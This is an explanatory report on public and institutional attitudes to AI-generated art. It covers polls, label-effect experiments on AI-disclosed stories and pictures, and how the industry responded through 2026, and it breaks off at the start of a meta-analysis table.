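# Public attitudes to generative AI in the arts and whether resistance will last

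## What the dispute is about and how attitudes are measured

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of existing pictures, recordings, texts or films and produces new ones, usually from a written request. Since 2022 anyone with an internet connection has been able to make pictures this way, and people can now make songs, stories and films too. Many people say they like a work less once they learn that AI made it, yet they often cannot tell AI work from human work and sometimes prefer it. Artists, companies and researchers disagree about where this resistance comes from and whether it will fade.

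### What generative AI can produce

Generative AI produces images in larger numbers than other kinds of art. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its users make 4 billion images a week. Its newest image model keeps a character or product looking the same through successive edits, turns a still picture into a short looping animation, and can produce an image in six seconds at low quality. In music, Suno sells software that generates whole songs, including vocals. Its chief executive, Shulman (2026), says in *Introducing v6* that a user can give the chorus to a gospel choir and leave the rest of the song alone, change a single word of a lyric, or start from a voice memo or a photograph. This is a seller's account, but the editing functions matter because they let a person steer a song at many points instead of only accepting or rejecting the result.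 Chatbots write fiction and poetry on request, from haiku to novels.

Film changed most during 2026. The startup Higgsfield AI made *The Cully Hill Boys*, a 110-minute action comedy with licensed celebrity likenesses, in four weeks for $2 million, half of it spent on AI computation, according to Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026). The drama *Dreams of Violets* took two months to make and cost less than $2,000, according to Fountain 0's company release *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026). Productions can also lose access to the tools they rely on. Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported that the feature-length cartoon missed its planned Cannes debut because OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video generator. AI is also used to generate performers. The British startup Particle6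 has created Tilly Norwood, an "actress" who exists only as AI output, and a clip for the film *As Deep as the Grave* recreates a younger Val Kilmer.

AI art is images, music, writing, film or performance that generative AI produces wholly or largely. For example, AI generated all the actors, voices and backdrops in the Chinese science-fiction thriller *Sanxingdui: Future Memories* (also called *Future Past* in English), according to The New Indian Express' *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026). In AI-assisted work, a person makes the main creative choices and AI does part of the production. *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production* (Heer, 2026) describes Paul Freeman working this way during a 2026 residency at Calgary's Central Library. In the 1990s Freeman made wall-sized collages by enlarging them piece by piece on a photocopier. For the library, he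 divided a small image into four and slowly expanded each part, trying many variations and adjusting the result in Photoshop. He used new software that chatbots had written to his instructions.

The amount of human labour does not determine which term applies. Nearly 100 people spent more than two years on the Chinese film. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, an American science-fiction film with a crew of about 31, uses AI images throughout but human voices and music. Its director, Zack London, says a full team worked 60-hour weeks for a year (*First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas*, 2026). The term AI art still fits a film whose images all come from AI, because AI has largely produced it, though the crew might well disagree.

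### From a state fair to the Oscars

The public dispute took shape around *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that Jason M. Allen, who runs a tabletop game studio, entered in the Colorado State Fair's digital art contest in 2022. He made it with Midjourney, a program that turns text into images, using at least 624 prompts. *Art Generated by AI Wins First Prize at Colorado State Fair*, published by AI Business, reports that Allen said he also refined "at least 10%" of it in Photoshop, which puts it closer to AI-assisted work than its reputation suggests. The picture won first place among emerging artists and $300.

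Roose (2022), in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*, reports that artists on Twitter then accused Allen of something close to cheating. He answered that he had submitted the work as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney" and had broken no rule. A spokeswoman for the Colorado Department of Agriculture, which oversees the fair, agreed that he had disclosed enough. The two judges had not known that Midjourney was an AI program, but both later told the spokeswoman that they would have given him the prize anyway. Some artists defended Allen, arguing that Midjourney was a tool like Photoshop and that good prompts take creativity. Allen then sought copyright in the picture, and the US Copyright Office refused. The resulting fight had lasted three years when 404 Media published *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*.

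The main events since then:

- 2023: While Hollywood's writers were on strike, partly over AI scripts, the Colorado fair began to require entrants to disclose AI, and 19 of its 55 digital entries used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023).
- 2024: Ai-Da, a humanoid robot, painted the pieces of a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing that later sold for $1.08 million, a sale that prompted Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint*.
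- September 2025: Reports that Hollywood agencies were scouting Tilly Norwood set off a flood of commentary, though Parris, in *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Movies and Music?*, thought the reports dubious.
- November 2025: With AI songs already appearing in the charts, Suno reached a settlement with Warner Music and agreed to retire its earlier models.
- June 2026: London's National Portrait Gallery was showing AI-generated images by the artist Es Devlin, the occasion for May (2026), in *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits*, to ask how artists should respond.
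- June 2026: New Oscar rules, which Wellings (2026), in *Oscars say AI cannot win awards for acting and writing*, explained, demanded human actors and writers but left AI free for visual effects and sound design.
- August 2026: A Belfast gallery's decision to show AI art split creative workers "down the middle", in the words of May (2026), in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point*.
- September 2026: Suno released the models that Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, described.
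- October 2026: *Sanxingdui* opened in Chinese cinemas.
- November 2026: The Academy reportedly ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for best animated feature, and its producer planned to appeal, as El Khyat (2026) wrote in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*.
- December 2026: The same film opened in Los Angeles as the "first-ever fully AI movie" in cinemas, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026), six weeks after the Chinese release.

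Galleries, record companies and award bodies have thus moved in different directions within the same few months, as have commentators. Pope Leo XIV has criticised AI as a danger to human creativity, while Yavuz (2026) wrote *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*.

The quarrels over prizes reflect a disagreement about what people value in art. Behavioral Scientist lists intention, effort, originality, communication and "essence", the trace that a maker leaves in a work. Essence is close to what researchers mean by authenticity, the sense that a work truly expresses the person who made it. The psychologist Ellen Winner and her colleagues isolated it in an experiment that did not involve AI. They showed people an original artwork and then an identical copy, which they attributed to the artist, the artist's assistant or a forger. People valued the assistant's copy below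 the artist's own, although both bore the artist's signature and would have fetched the same price. Winner attributes this to viewers' belief that they are reading the traces of the artist's mind. If so, better image quality alone would not remove the objection to AI art.

### Three things that go by the name of attitude

A stated opinion is an answer to a general question, such as whether AI should make music at all. Pollsters often report it as net interest, which is the share of people more interested in a work because AI was used minus the share less interested. If 15% are more interested, 45% are less interested and the rest see no difference, net interest is −30 percentage points. Respondents give up nothing by answering, and each imagines a different work.

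A rating is a judgement of one picture, song or story, and it can be high even when the rater disapproves of AI art in general. The Colorado judges made such a judgement when they awarded the prize. When they later said that knowing about the AI would have changed nothing, they were stating an opinion about their own behaviour, which nobody could check.

Behaviour, meaning how people spend their money and time, is harder to fake but also harder to interpret. By the morning of its release, the AI film *Sanxingdui* had taken 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) in advance sales, The New Indian Express reported, though it cost more than 10 million yuan to make. Yet short AI dramas on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, drew more than 200 billion views in September. Watching a free clip is different from buying a cinema ticket, and neither necessarily reflects a view about AI. One woman who saw the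 film at a preview said she would not have paid to see it, given its quality, but might pay for an AI film as good as *Avatar*.

### The label effect in numbers

To separate dislike of AI from dislike of a bad film, experimenters hold the work fixed and change only what people believe about it. The label effect is the resulting change in ratings. Suppose 200 people see the same painting and rate it from 1 to 7. Half of them read that a painter made it, and their average rating is 5.0. The other half read that AI made it, and their average is 4.6. The standard deviation, which expresses how widely individual ratings spread around their group's average, is 1.3 in both groups. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

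(4.6 − 5.0) / 1.3 = −0.4 / 1.3 ≈ −0.3

The minus sign means that the AI label lowered the ratings. Dividing by the standard deviation makes studies with different scales comparable. If another study used a scale from 0 to 100 and found averages of 70 and 64 with a standard deviation of 20, its effect would also be −0.3, even though a gap of 6 points looks larger than one of 0.4.

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. Suppose we pick one person at random from each group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the person who saw the painter's name will give the higher rating about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no influence. The two groups' ratings overlap heavily, and many people who read "AI" like the painting more than people who read "painter" do.

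The average also doesn't show how many people mark the work down, or by how much. A gap of 0.4 could arise because everyone deducts 0.4 points, or because one person in five deducts two points and the rest deduct nothing. These two patterns would probably change differently over time, so individual ratings are worth examining where a study allows it.

In a hidden-origin test, people judge works without being told who or what made them, so the test compares the works themselves. The results can favour AI even when a label effect persists. People can prefer an AI picture when they don't know its origin and still mark it down once they know AI made it.

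### Threats and norms

Explanations of the resistance draw on a few terms from psychology. One is economic threat, the belief that AI endangers jobs or income, whether one's own or those of artists. People who have never sold a drawing can therefore hold it too. In a 2022 tweet that Roose quoted, the digital artist RJ Palmer wrote, "This thing wants our jobs". By 2026, almost half of the UK illustrators in a survey by their trade association had lost work to generative AI, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026).

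Identity threat is the belief that AI undermines what makes humans, or a particular group, distinctive. Allen expressed it when he told Roose, "A.I. won. Humans lost," a remark that does not concern wages. Illustrators may feel this threat and the threat to their income at once, since drawing is both their living and a skill they have built their lives around, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

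Neither term covers the complaint that companies trained their models on artists' work without asking. Palmer made that complaint too. Suno's licensed models partly address it, but they do not address the worries about jobs and human distinctiveness.

A social norm is a shared belief about how people behave (a descriptive norm) or should behave (an injunctive norm). The two can conflict, as when an illustrator believes that most colleagues use AI and that most of them disapprove of it. A visitor to the 2023 Colorado fair who learned that about a third of the digital entries used AI might conclude that the practice was becoming normal. The fair's disclosure rule forbade nothing, but Allen called it a "discriminatory mark", according to Smithsonian magazine, and took it as a message about what artists ought to do. Platforms can send a stronger message, as the portfolio site ArtStation did when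 it moved against AI art in September 2026 (Foley, 2026, *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*).

### Four meanings of persistence

The claim that resistance will persist can mean four things: people will keep telling pollsters that they dislike AI art, the label effect will stay the same size in new experiments, institutions will keep or tighten their rules against AI art, or people will keep declining to buy it. Each forecast needs its own evidence, because some could turn out true and others false.

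If AI pictures improve, people could buy more of them even if the AI label lowers ratings as much as it does now. Suppose people who do not know the pictures' origin come to rate AI pictures 5.6 and human pictures 5.0. If the label still lowers ratings by 0.4 points, labelled AI pictures would score 5.2, and buyers who choose the pictures they rate highest would switch to AI. Sales could also rise without any change in taste if sellers left the labels off.

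Institutions' rules can differ from public attitudes because institutions answer to their members as well as to the public. The Academy can exclude an AI film from a prize category while cinemas sell tickets for it. A record company can license its catalogue to an AI firm while listeners still tell pollsters that they object.

A single poll also cannot show how stated opinions will change. Suppose a poll finds that people over 60 object to AI art more than people under 30. This could be an age effect, in which people grow more averse as they get older, so today's young people will come to object too. It could instead be a cohort effect, in which people who grew up before generative AI keep the views they formed then, so resistance shrinks as younger generations replace them. Events such as a wave of layoffs or a much-loved AI film can also cause a period effect, which shifts opinion in every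 age group at once and can hide either pattern for years. Telling these effects apart requires asking people of different ages the same questions over a long time, and generative AI has been in wide public use only since 2022.

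## What people say in opinion polls

A good poll can show how many people object to AI art at a given moment and which uses they object to. The best polls so far are American. In nearly all of them, people who dislike AI art far outnumber those who find it appealing. Many others say they don't mind it, and the size of that group depends heavily on how the pollster words the question.

### Finding out later that AI made it

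Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults from June 9 to 15, 2025. It recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random nationwide and weights the answers to match the adult population, so its figures deserve more trust than those from polls of volunteers. It takes no policy positions and gets most of its money from its parent organisation, The Pew Charitable Trusts.

Half of the sample, 2,505 people, were asked to imagine seeing a painting they really liked and later finding out that AI had made it. Of these, 49% said they would like the painting less, 48% said their views would not change and 3% said they would like it more. The other 2,518 people answered an almost identical question about a song. Among them, 38% said they would like the song less, 58% said their views would not change and 3% said they would like it more.

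The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points for the full sample, which implies about 2.3 points for each half. The 11-point gap between the painting and the song is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But because different people answered the two questions, the figures cannot show how many people would mind an AI painting but not an AI song.

Pew also put five scenarios from outside the arts to one half of the sample or the other:

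| What the respondent finds out | More negative | No change | More positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate used AI to write a speech they liked | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| AI will decide on their loan application | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| AI wrote a news article that taught them a lot | 56% | 36% | 7% |
| AI made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| AI recommended their doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% | 13% |
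| A helpful customer service agent was a chatbot | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| AI created a song they liked | 38% | 58% | 3% |

Americans evidently do not single out art for disapproval. Of the seven, the song drew the fewest negative answers, the painting fell in the middle, and the speech drew the most. This may be because the candidate takes credit for words that AI wrote, while nobody in the painting question claims to have painted the picture. If an admired painter turned out to have used AI secretly, people might react more as they did to the speech.

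The positive answers differ too. While 13% would feel better about a medical treatment if AI had recommended it, apparently because they expect AI to choose better than a doctor, only 3% would like a painting or a song more if AI had made it.

According to Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 54% of White adults would like the painting less, compared with 49% of Asian, 40% of Hispanic and 34% of Black adults. Younger adults object more than older ones.

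Few Americans who see high risks in AI mention art when asked why. Pew asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 22%, was that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Only 4% mentioned harm to education or to art and artists, and 1% said that AI hurts creativity. Yet when Pew asked all respondents directly about creative thinking, 53% expected AI to make people worse at it and 16% expected it to make them better. Many people thus hold a negative view that they would not have volunteered, and such views may be easier to change than grievances they raise themselves.

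These figures date from mid-2025, and opinion has probably become more negative since. Net interest in AI music fell from −13 to −20 points between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), and Gallup found that Americans' views of AI in general became less favorable in 2026.

### How much of the work AI does

Pew's questions did not specify whether a person had any part in making the painting or the song. Béchard, a novelist and journalist, and Kreiman, a professor at Harvard Medical School, specified this in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*. They surveyed 150 US residents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research online. Each person named a favourite work of art, with answers ranging from Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the television series *Gilmore Girls*, and then imagined learning that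 AI had created it with no human involvement at any point. More than 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings would not change and nearly 5% said they would like it more.

The 62% figure is higher than Pew's 49%, but several things could explain the gap. People care more about a favourite work than an imaginary painting, and the question ruled out any human contribution. Béchard and Kreiman's respondents were also paid volunteers, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

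They also asked whether people who use AI to make art should count as artists, and many answers depended on how involved the person was. While 13% said yes, 31% said no and 13% were unsure, the largest group, 42%, said yes only if the person gives the AI significant guidance. A small majority would therefore call these people artists in at least some cases. "Significant" is open to interpretation, however, and Jason Allen's 624 prompts for his Colorado prize-winner would presumably satisfy some of these respondents and not others.

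A far larger survey found a similar pattern in advertising, where illustrators, writers and actors earn part of their living. *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* draws on the Business in Society survey, which Gallup runs with Bentley University. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 US adults from May 4 to 11, 2026. For the 2023 wave, Bentley-Gallup used a panel whose members Gallup picks at random by telephone number and postal address.

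75% of Americans find it acceptable for a business to let employees brainstorm or draft advertisements with AI, provided the business clearly discloses this. Acceptance drops to 53% when AI creates the final text, images or videos. When AI creates the people or voices in an advertisement, 62% call it unacceptable even with clear disclosure, so at most 38% accept it. AI generates the finished product in both of these last two cases, but in the second it also takes the place of a performer's face or voice.

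Film audiences raise the same objection. National Research Group, working with the Hollywood news site TheWrap, found that 56% of people thought AI actors would never be as good as human ones, while 7% thought they already were. Almost three in five said it would be unacceptable for a studio to release a film whose script AI had written from scratch.

The belief that AI actors cannot match human ones is a prediction about quality, so a convincing performance could prove it wrong. But people who find an AI script unacceptable may still object however good it is. National Research Group also found that for every kind of content it asked about, the largest group said the use of AI would not affect their interest. People can evidently disapprove of the use of AI without expecting to avoid the result.

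Museums may use AI to produce material that accompanies the art. The American Alliance of Museums (AAM) and Wilkening Consulting run a yearly survey of museum-goers, which had 98,904 respondents at 202 museums in 2025. An open question asked whether museums were trustworthy. It did not mention AI, but AI came up often enough that the analysts studied those comments separately, as AAM's *AI in Museums and Community Trust* describes. Some visitors feared invented facts or the replacement of staff. Others called AI images theft, or wanted museums to keep their focus on things people had made.

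In January 2026 AAM followed this up by asking a representative sample of 2,045 US adults to choose the statement closest to their own expectations. The largest group, 43%, expected humans to develop everything a museum publishes, including emails. Another 29% accepted AI for emails and general website text but not for exhibition text, and 19% accepted AI for brainstorming exhibition text but not for writing it. Only 9% were happy for staff to use AI whenever they wanted.

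AAM combines the first two groups and concludes that over 70% want no AI in exhibitions. That figure may be slightly too high, because people who accepted AI for both emails and brainstorming had no answer that fitted. The question was also about texts about objects, not the objects themselves. Still, the responses suggest that people expect more human work in an exhibition than in a museum's everyday correspondence.

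In Gallup's survey, 59% of Democrats, 49% of independents and 36% of Republicans viewed AI advertising negatively, whereas AAM found little difference across the political spectrum. Trust in business may explain part of the contrast, since Gallup asked about companies and found that Republicans trust them more to use AI responsibly.

### Italy and Russia

Italians often regard AI works as technically good and convincing but rarely accept them as fully creative, according to Micalizzi's 2026 paper *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions*. The study combined experiments and interviews with an online questionnaire for a representative sample of Italians. It was part of a project hosted by Pegaso University that ran from May 2023 to June 2024, according to Neater's *Artificial Creativity*, so the evidence is older than the publication date suggests.

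An earlier paper from the project, *L’atteggiamento verso i prodotti creativi computazionali*, gives detailed scores. Micalizzi and Epifani (2025) asked 2,638 people how far they agreed with 14 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, then sorted them into a critical group and an accepting one. The averages imply that about 40% of the sample belonged to the critical group, and women were more worried than men.

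The critical group's average agreement with the statement that AI products can be called creative was 1.87, compared with 3.34 for the accepting group. The two groups hardly differed on quality. Average agreement that AI products are of very low quality was 2.71 among the critics and 2.63 among the others, both below the midpoint of 3. So even in 2024, when the tools were much weaker than today's, the critics did not, on the whole, think the work was bad. They denied that it counted as creative, so better software will not necessarily change their minds.

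The division into two camps needs some caution because Micalizzi and Epifani set their sorting procedure to form two groups, which it would have done with almost any set of answers. Italians' attitudes may well be spread evenly from hostile to enthusiastic, with most people somewhere in between.

Russian polls are more recent, but companies with something to sell paid for or organised them. In November 2026 the streaming service KION Music and the technology site Hi-Tech Mail published a joint poll in which 59% of respondents said that people in creative professions should not use AI in their work. In the same poll, 60% thought AI in the arts lowers the cultural level of society, 28% thought this depends on how far the technology spreads and 12% saw no such threat. Sostav's *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026) reported these results without a sample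 size or a description of how the companies found their respondents. The telecoms company MTS promoted the poll, and CNews headlined its story *Более половины россиян против применения ИИ в искусстве* (2026), meaning "More than half of Russians oppose the use of AI in art". That may be true of Russians in general or only of people who use these companies' services.

Three months earlier, a survey of more than 1,100 Russians by the bookseller Litres and the research agency Magram MR had found almost the opposite. In that survey, 60% had a positive attitude to AI-generated content, according to CNews' *60% россиян положительно относятся к контенту, созданному ИИ* (2026). In a third survey, by the music-marketing bureau (Uni)verse, 43% of respondents from Moscow, St Petersburg and other cities with over a million people saw no problem with AI music as long as it was well made and sounded good,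 according to Piter.tv's *Более 75% слушателей захотели знать о маркировке ИИ музыки*.

The difference between 60% of Russians in favour in August and 59% against in November probably reflects different questions rather than a change in opinion. The August question was about "content", which can include a product description or a funny video, while the November question was about whether artists ought to use AI in their own work. (Uni)verse also specified good quality in its question, which removed one common reason for saying no. Russia's 59% and Pew's 49% don't show that Russians are more hostile than Americans either, because the Russian question was about what artists should do and Pew's was about how a person would feel about a painting.

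### No fixed order of art forms

If people objected to AI mainly because of some property of an art form, such as the presence of a human body or voice, different polls should rank the forms in roughly the same order. They do not. When Béchard and Kreiman asked which kinds of art AI could acceptably create, more than a third of respondents named digital art, with poetry and fiction close behind. Podcasts, television shows and films came last. In the Russian poll, film was near the top and literature near the bottom:

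| Art form | Russians who accept the use of AI in it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 33% |
| Film | 32% |
| Music | 25% |
| Visual art | 18% |
| Literature | 11% |
| Theatre | 10% |

Part of the difference must come from how the question is worded. Creating a film with AI means replacing its actors and crew, whereas using AI in film can mean cleaning up the sound. Architects and film crews also already rely on a lot of software, so one more program may seem less intrusive in their work than in a novel or on a stage.

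Béchard and Kreiman suggest familiarity as another reason. People may have grown used to early AI products that made pictures and text quickly, while convincing AI films were still rare. If they are right, AI films should become more acceptable as they reach cinemas, which began to happen in late 2026. But familiarity cannot fully explain these attitudes, because National Research Group found that AI put people off music albums and podcasts more than any other kind of content it asked about, even though AI songs are not rare.

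Answers also vary by musical genre. KION Music and Hi-Tech Mail asked which genres people would refuse to hear AI perform. Classical music was named most often (22%), followed by singer-songwriter music (15%), the Russian urban ballads known as chanson (12%), rock (11%), and jazz, punk and blues (about 9% each). Listeners prize classical performers for their skill and singer-songwriters for singing about their own lives, so effort and authenticity may both influence the answers. However, the differences are small, and a genre's popularity could also affect them.

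### Most people want to know

Far more people want AI-made work to be labelled than oppose the use of AI to make it. In the November Russian poll, 93% wanted some kind of marking on AI content and 59% opposed creative professionals using AI, so at least 34% wanted marking but did not oppose that use. More than 75% of (Uni)verse's respondents wanted labels on songs made entirely by AI.

American answers are similar but depend more on the context. In AAM's survey, 45% wanted to know every time a museum uses AI to write something, 36% wanted to know about exhibitions but not emails, and 19% did not need to be told. About three-quarters of Pew's respondents said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a picture, video or text, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could.

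A wish for labels is weak evidence of resistance, because a listener might want them to avoid AI songs, to satisfy curiosity, or to judge a singer's voice fairly.

### How the question shapes the answer

Pew's inclusion of the option "not change your views" greatly affects how the result looks. Of the people who expected their opinion of the painting to change, 94% (49 out of 52) expected it to get worse, so a pollster who left out the middle option might have reported that Americans overwhelmingly turn against AI paintings. With the option included, a pollster could report equally accurately that half of Americans would like the painting as much or more. Neither report gives a fair picture by itself.

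People who gave the middle answer also hold different views. Some do not care who made a picture. Others may still like how it looks but feel disappointed or think less of whoever showed it to them. Some have probably never thought about it. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer elsewhere in the survey, and 14% chose it even when the topic was AI's role in weather forecasting. The painting question had no such option and fewer than 1% skipped it, so most undecided people presumably said their views would not change.

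Poll results also differ depending on whether people are asked if they like something or if they would allow it. Gallup found that 49% of Americans viewed AI advertising negatively, 32% were neutral and only 19% viewed it positively. Yet 53% found it acceptable for AI to create the final text or images. At least a third of Americans must therefore accept this use of AI without viewing AI advertising positively. This tolerance may matter more to advertisers than enthusiasm, because they only need people not to object to their methods.

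Polls find more opposition when they ask about consent. In about 2023, the record-industry body IFPI surveyed over 43,000 music fans in 26 countries. According to Mixmag MENA's *New survey finds that most music fans want restrictions on AI*, 74% said that AI should not impersonate artists without their consent, and 76% said that it should not use music without permission. IFPI represents companies that own music rights, and its questions described uses that the artist had not agreed to. A person could agree with both statements and still enjoy a song by a model trained only on licensed recordings. The more recent Gallup result is harder to attribute to concerns about consent, since most Americans rejected artificial people and voices even though the question assumed full disclosure and did not mention theft.

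In Pew's scenario, respondents like a painting before they learn that AI made it, so some of the 49% may be reacting to feeling fooled. A gallery that labelled the picture as AI-made from the start would avoid this reaction, though it might provoke others.

Respondents also picture different works when they read that AI "made" something. Micalizzi and Epifani note that each answer in their survey probably reflects the AI works that person has encountered. As those works change, the average answer could change too, even if people's principles stay the same.

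Finally, nearly all these questions ask people to predict their own reactions. People may overstate their dislike if they think that decent people side with artists, or understate it if they want to seem open-minded. Opposition can also shrink quickly when a question involves paying, even hypothetically. In the November Russian poll, 59% said that creative professionals should not use AI, but only 37% said they would pay more for music, films and other works made without it.

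## Experiments that change only the label on a work

Experiments on the label effect record how people rate an actual picture or story, not how they expect to react to one. On average, the AI label lowers ratings a little. The drop is larger when people judge a work's meaning or worth than when they say how much they like it. It also tends to be larger when the same people see some works labeled as AI-made and others labeled as human-made.

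### How such an experiment works

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports a typical experiment. The researchers chose five short stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022, so the writers had presumably used no AI. They recruited 1,800 Americans through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They gave each person one story at random, along with one of three statements about its origin: an AI model generated it, a participant in an earlier study wrote it, or a participant in an earlier study wrote it using an AI model. Everyone then read the story and rated its appeal. The researchers excluded people who failed either of two attention checks and compared the three groups' ratings.

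Each story appears with all three statements, so a dull story pulls down all three averages alike. Random assignment spreads harsh critics and AI enthusiasts about evenly across the groups. Any gap too large to be due to chance must therefore come from what people read about the story's origin. This holds regardless of who or what produced the work, and several of the experiments described below used only AI works.

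A label can change several beliefs at once. Someone who reads that AI wrote a story may conclude that it took seconds to make, that nobody meant anything by it, or that the software copied other writers. An experiment that changes only the label measures the combined effect of these beliefs. To separate them, researchers have to ask participants about each belief or vary it independently.

### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

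The experiment with prize-winning stories was the last of 16 that Raj and colleagues ran between March 2023 and June 2024, with 27,491 participants in all. They preregistered every one, filing their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. In the other 15 experiments, participants read poems or stories that ChatGPT had written.

Disclosing AI use lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, gives an effect size of 0.24 in favour of the human label. At that size, a randomly chosen reader who believes a person wrote the text will rate it higher than a randomly chosen reader who believes AI wrote it about 57 times in 100. Disclosure lowered ratings by a statistically significant amount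 in 14 of the 16 experiments.

Most of the series consisted of attempts to find conditions in which this penalty would shrink or grow. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes them one by one:

| What the researchers varied | Experiments | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First-person or third-person writing | 2 | No consistent change |
| Poetry or prose, and the emotional tone | 1 | No reliable change |
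| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | 2 | Contradictory results |
| Judging the text as art or for objective quality | 1 | None |
| Reading first about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | 1 | None |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and other human traits | 5 | Larger in one, unchanged in four |
| Describing the AI as a person's tool or collaborator | 4 | No reduction |

Some of these attempts seemed to work at first. In one experiment, the AI label lowered the ratings of stories about aliens less than those of stories about people, which suggested that readers mainly minded a machine writing about human life. That explanation did not hold up when Raj and colleagues tried again with 3,510 people, using new stories and adding some about robots. The advantage of alien stories disappeared, and the label now lowered the ratings of stories about animals more than those of stories about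 people.

The researchers also asked readers to rate a story's good and bad qualities separately, to test whether AI writing leaves people with mixed feelings. Readers found a story less appealing when it had an AI label, but their feelings about it were no more mixed.

Readers' ratings of the prize-winning stories fell by almost the same amount whether they thought AI had worked alone (0.393 raw points on the rating scale) or a person had used it (0.390). People had written all five stories, so flaws in AI prose cannot explain the drop. Writers who admit to some help from AI would apparently be rated about as low as if they had given it all the credit. However, the human author in this experiment was an anonymous study participant, and readers might be more forgiving towards a novelist they already admire.

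Prolific also tends to attract people who are comfortable with technology (Dolan, 2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*). The general public could therefore react differently.

### An earlier preprint with a different answer

The same three researchers had reached a milder conclusion in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a March 2023 preprint. According to its abstract, disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on ratings of creative or descriptive short stories, but lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. They took this to mean that people might object to AI only in content they see as distinctly human.

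In the story experiment, 1,383 people each read a factual or fictional text about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the *Mona Lisa*. Among the 1,342 people in the poem experiment, the label effect ranged from −0.14 for enjoyment to −0.18 for creativity. The poem experiment later became the first of the 16. The story experiment appears to be the pilot that the researchers left out of their combined results because it included non-fiction. They say that including it gives similar results.

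Leaving the pilot out is defensible, but its result still needs explaining, because its fictional stories showed no label effect either. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because an experiment with nearly 1,400 people would almost certainly have detected an effect of −0.24. The choice of topics may have mattered, since readers may not expect a text about the moon landing to express its author's feelings. Raj and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted differently in early 2023, when ChatGPT was still a novelty. If so, the penalty grew as the novelty wore off, which is the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity led to acceptance.

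In the preprint, people who knew AI tools well marked down first-person poems somewhat less, though the evidence was weak. This suggested that familiarity might increase acceptance, but across the 16 experiments the researchers found no consistent difference by familiarity with AI or by demographic group.

Later papers have sometimes cited only the preprint's finding of a penalty. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) lists it among studies with "anti-AI findings" and omits the result for stories. Raj withdrew the preprint in June 2024, the month the series of experiments ended.

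### Authenticity and identity threat

In eight of the 16 experiments, Raj and colleagues asked readers how authentic the writing seemed. They used the answers in a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the AI label's effect on ratings came through lower perceived authenticity. They first estimated how far the label lowered ratings overall, then how far it lowered perceived authenticity and how closely authenticity tracked the ratings. Finally, they compared readers who found the writing equally authentic to see whether the label still made a difference.

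*The authenticity penalty* reports a total effect of −0.327, of which −0.292, or about nine-tenths, passed through authenticity. The remaining −0.034 was too small to distinguish from zero.

This fits Winner's finding that people value traces of an artist's mind, but it is weaker evidence than the label effect. The researchers could randomize the labels but not readers' beliefs about authenticity, so a reader who dislikes a story for some other reason may call it inauthentic as a result. Some readers may also regard AI writing as inauthentic by definition, so the question about authenticity would partly measure whether they believed the label.

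In some of the experiments, several other beliefs accounted for the penalty about as well as authenticity did, including beliefs about how much effort the writing took and how well its author understood human feelings. Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity because it accounted for the penalty every time they measured it and still predicted ratings when they controlled for the other measures. Authenticity may also be a convenient name for several beliefs about what a writer puts into a story.

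Raj and colleagues measured identity threat in two experiments with about 900 people each, and it did not explain the lower ratings in either. This counts against the proposal in *Defending humankind*, based on four other experiments, that people mark down AI art to defend human uniqueness. However, a questionnaire can only detect a threat that people notice and are willing to report. The researchers report no comparable test of economic threat, so their results do not show whether worries about artists' jobs contribute to the lower ratings.

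### Meaning suffers more than beauty

For pictures, the broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), Alwin de Rooij of Tilburg University gathered experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. They compared responses to art with an AI label with responses to art that had a human label or none. He sorted the results by the kind of judgement people made:

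| Kind of judgement | Examples | Studies | Effect sizes | Average label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
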